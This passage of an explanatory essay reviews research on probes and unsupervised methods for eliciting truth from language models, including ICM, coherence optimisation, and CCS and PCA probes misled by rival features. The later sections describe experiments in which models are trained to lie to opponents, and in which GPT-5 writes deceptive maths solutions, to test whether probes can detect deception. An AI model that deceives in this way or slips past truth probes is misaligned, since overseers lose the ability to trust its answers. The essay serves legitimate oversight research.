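Farquhar's group raised the problem that many prominent features satisfy simple consistency checks. Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses this problem, but they did not plant such a feature in any of their experiments, so the claim remains untested. In their most relevant experiment, they instead made the target obscure. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They say the method can find only concepts that are salient to the model. It therefore shares the weakness of CCS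 and PCA when a rival feature is more salient than truth.

Two results from Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM finds more than human opinion. In one test, they asked a model which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. Labels from ICM led to about 80 per cent accuracy, the same as correct labels, while human annotators managed 60 per cent. A method that had found only what these annotators would say should have scored about 60. In the other test, they added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched ICM's. Models did worse with these labels than with ICM's, so ICM's errors were not random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. But labels that followed a consistent rival to truth, one that gives the same answers to most questions, would also have systematic errors.

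They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This comes closest to a test of unsupervised elicitation on a frontier model, but it did not use a contrast-pair probe. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the replies, so the test measured their quality and not whether the labels had followed truth or a rival.

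In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of why methods of this kind work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a model assigns to the whole set, with each answer predicted from the earlier ones. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so the model can compress a coherent set well. ICM is a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

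They prove that compressible answers generalise better from labelled examples. Let L be the number of bits needed to describe a set of answers, and N the number of questions with correct labels. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on the labelled questions differs from the accuracy on all questions by at most

√[(2L + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is about 11 percentage points for answers that take 10 bits to describe, and 32 points for answers that take 100. The bound applies to any set of answers, true or not. If a rival takes fewer bits to describe than truth does, the bound is tighter for the rival, and the rival also has higher coherence when the search uses no labels.

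The theorem also requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of all the questions. If people can label only the easy ones, the theorem gives no guarantee for the hard ones.

A second theorem supports using a pretrained model to measure compression, because such a model approximates the process that generated the data. Qiu and colleagues caution that this maximises only a lower bound on accuracy and does not make the method the best available. The method may also fail to pick out truth, because a pretrained model approximates what people write, and a widespread misconception may take fewer bits to describe than the correct answer.

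Their experiments support a loose link between coherence and accuracy. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong solutions to hard maths problems. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions raised each other's probability more, so a score based on coherence could distinguish the two kinds. Lies that all supported a single consistent story would be a harder test.

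In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues used coherence to improve a small Llama model's answers to 100 maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 per cent, but that figure is high partly because it uses the highest of 40 noisy scores. In preliminary runs, the search sometimes collapsed, which the researchers attribute to answers that were coherent but often wrong, and someone without labels would not know when to stop the search.

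### What a few labels can do

Suppose a search returns one candidate that matches the truth exactly and a thousand wrong ones, each of which agrees with the truth on a random half of the questions. One correct label eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 20 labels, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 1,000 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 0.001. Even the million combinations that Roger mentioned would be reduced to about one.

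The number of candidates therefore matters little. What matters is how often each wrong candidate agrees with the truth:

| Agreement with the truth | Expected survivors of 1,000 after 20 labels | Labels needed to reduce this to 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 0.001 | 20 |
| 90 per cent | 122 | 132 |
| 99 per cent | 818 | 1,375 |
| 100 per cent of the questions people can check | 1,000 | No number is enough |

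The last row describes the human simulator, which passes every test on questions that people answer correctly, however many there are. A few labels can therefore rule out candidates based on arbitrary answers, the mood of a text or an extra word at the end of the prompt, but not one based on an opinion that happens to be right on every question people can check.

Real probes also make mistakes. A probe for truth with 71 per cent accuracy, the average for CCS in 2022, would answer 20 random questions without an error only about once in a thousand attempts, so discarding every candidate that makes an error would almost certainly discard this one.

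A researcher has to compare scores instead, which takes more labelled questions. On 20 questions, the 71 per cent probe would get about 14 right, but about 58 of 1,000 guessing candidates would get at least 14. On 100 questions, the probe would get about 71 right, and the expected number of guessing candidates, out of 1,000, that did as well would be about 0.02.

### Rivals in maths problems and political statements

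Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods that work on standard datasets still work on less convenient data. They tried methods that use no labels, such as CCS and PCA. They also tried easy-to-hard generalisation, training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applying it to a harder task.

The study also included methods that use only the model's outputs. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, puts the model's own earlier answers in the prompt as examples and repeats this several times. The study used it in place of ICM because earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The experiments in this part of the study used Llama 3.1 8B.

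In the first set of tests, each prompt showed a maths problem from GSM8K with a correct and an incorrect solution, and claimed that the first was more correct than the second. The method had to judge the claim. The researchers then gave one of the solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant advantage:

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer agreed with the solution | Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points |
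| Punctuation | The solution had extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |

Each feature matched the right answer only half the time, so the features were equally uninformative about the truth. Canavan and colleagues think the effects differ because a professor's view is more salient to the model than grammar is. Testing only the change of tense would have made the methods look robust.

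The next test used competing features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the version that Canavan and colleagues used, each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's results matched the political labels. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the results still matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones for every method except ensembles of PCA probes. This was true even of the probe trained on true and false statements about numbers.

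This result is relevant to the dispute between Burns and Huben over rivals to truth that the prompt does not mention. The prompt here named no person or party whose beliefs the model might simulate, so an ordinary prompt can be enough for probes to find a political feature instead of truth. The probes may have combined "this statement is left-wing" with the final word, as earlier probes had combined "Banana" with the label, so the result does not show that Llama represents what left-wing people believe.

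Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a set of readers' comments from news sites. Each prompt claimed either that a comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit. When the claim was about explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. So the model's understanding of the claim was not enough to direct the search to the right feature.

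### Unbalanced answers and questions without a right answer

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0 to 100 per cent to see what happens when the correct answers are not evenly split between "Yes" and "No". When every solution was wrong, every "Yes" text was false, so subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts should have removed most of the information about truth.

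With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with balanced data, as expected, but with only wrong solutions they did as well or better. One possible explanation is that Llama rejected some wrong solutions more strongly than others, and the probes used the variation that remained after normalisation, which removes only the constant part of a feature. This wouldn't explain why correct solutions had a different effect. Most methods also had trouble distinguishing malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training mainly on safe examples.

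To test questions with no right answer, Canavan and colleagues gave the larger Llama 3.1 70B a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would give high scores to correct maths solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the value judgements.

They measured this by the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions. If the maths scores are 3 and −3 and the political scores are 1 and −1, the share is 90 per cent, because the maths scores are much further apart. If both sets of scores are 3 and −3, the share is 50 per cent. No method reached 60 per cent without labels for the task itself. Some of the methods that fell short still ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

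Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in an accompanying post that the methods failed for different reasons. Some, including CCS, had learned to distinguish maths from politics. The CCS loss makes this more likely because it rewards any confident split that is consistent within pairs. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Confident scores for value judgements are a further difficulty for Burns's plan to recognise human opinion by its uncertainty.

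### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ways of improving the methods. One is to combine many probes, in the hope that some track truth even if the most salient one doesn't. The other is to use labels from an easy task to steer a search on the hard task.

For the ensembles, they took 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the leading principal components, and added up their scores. They set the weights in one of two ways:

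- **By consensus.** The procedure adds the probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half the questions.
- **By easy labels.** Each probe gets a weight according to its AUROC on the statements about numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

Consensus needs no labels, but it can only strengthen what the probes already have in common. If most of them partly track something other than truth, the combined probe will too. Labels for easy statements could help more. A component that tracks political leaning should be near chance on statements about numbers, so it would get little weight. But a component that tracks common belief would do very well on them, since people know which numbers are larger.

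The researchers also trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. In principle, the labels exclude directions that fail on the easy questions, while the CCS loss favours directions that remain consistent on the hard ones. However, the combined loss does not penalise a rival direction that satisfies both conditions.

The clearest success came on LIAR, where ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning. On Civil Comments, the ensembles still tracked the stronger rival. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble with easy labels was less accurate on the maths solutions than the better methods. Rescaling the probes so that no single one dominated the total made ensembles worse on the problems with a professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues describe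 the gains as partial because the ensembles avoided tracking some rivals, but no method did well on every kind of test.

The study did not try fine-tuning the model, as Wen and colleagues did with ICM's labels. Its Llama models date from 2024, so it doesn't show how contrast-pair probes would behave in the far more capable models of 2026. The researchers also say that their dataset mixing maths and politics is not realistic. Still, their main warning applies to any model. People would use these methods where they have no correct labels, so a probe that had found the wrong feature could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

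### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Probes trained on labelled data can also fail to separate truth from a rival feature. Jayabahu (2026) studied this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should report the secret number when an ally asks for it and the other number when an opponent asks.

| Who asks | Secret number | Prescribed answer |
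| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent | 0 | 1 |
| Opponent | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret number using only conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The secret number and the prescribed answer are then the same in every example, so labels for one are also labels for the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. No amount of such data can show which of the two the probe has learned to read.

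With opponents, the secret number and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 as a detector of the secret number must have an AUROC of 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A very low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to opponents in every test conversation. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with opponents over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, labelled with the secret number, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the secret number, and the first probe had tracked something closer to the prescribed answer.

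Results from other models show that the training examples were consistent with both possibilities. Two models learned to give opponents the same answer whatever the secret number was. Probes trained on these models' exchanges with allies still tracked the number fairly well with opponents, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu found that two probes can both be perfectly accurate on one kind of case and still disagree almost as much as possible on another. One probe was trained on conversations with allies under one set of instructions, and the other on conversations with allies under a different set. Under the first set, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same conversations with opponents, they had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986.

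Training on both kinds of conversation separated the two labels, but the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. The second probe also needed labelled examples of the model lying, which nobody will have for a model that has not yet been caught lying.

Another limitation is that the prompt states the secret number, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive opponents, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This makes simple copying a less likely explanation, but the model lied to opponents less reliably in that version.

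### Cases on which the candidates disagree

In each of these studies, the useful evidence came from cases where truth and another candidate gave different answers. The professor's opinion did harm because it was wrong half the time, but those errors also let the researchers see what the probes had followed. The difference between Jayabahu's two Llama probes showed only when an opponent asked the question.

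A researcher can find the questions on which two probes disagree without any labels, for example by running both probes on 10,000 unlabelled questions and listing those they answer differently. If the probes agree on 99 per cent, the list has about 100 questions. If the researcher labelled 20 of the 10,000 at random, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none of them was on the list. Labelling 20 questions from the list would be more useful, because each one with a definite yes-no answer would show that one probe is right and the other wrong.

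The method works only if someone can settle at least some of the questions on the list, whether by calculation, by experiment or by waiting for an event. If truth and human opinion differ only on questions that nobody can settle, the list shows what is in dispute but not which probe to trust.

A researcher can then construct a similar case in which the answer is known, as in Jayabahu's game and the quirky models. But a probe that passes the constructed test may fail on the real case. Jayabahu trained probes on both allies and opponents in the original game, then applied them to the version where Gemma had to work out the number. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000, so the information was present, but the old direction no longer classified the cases correctly.
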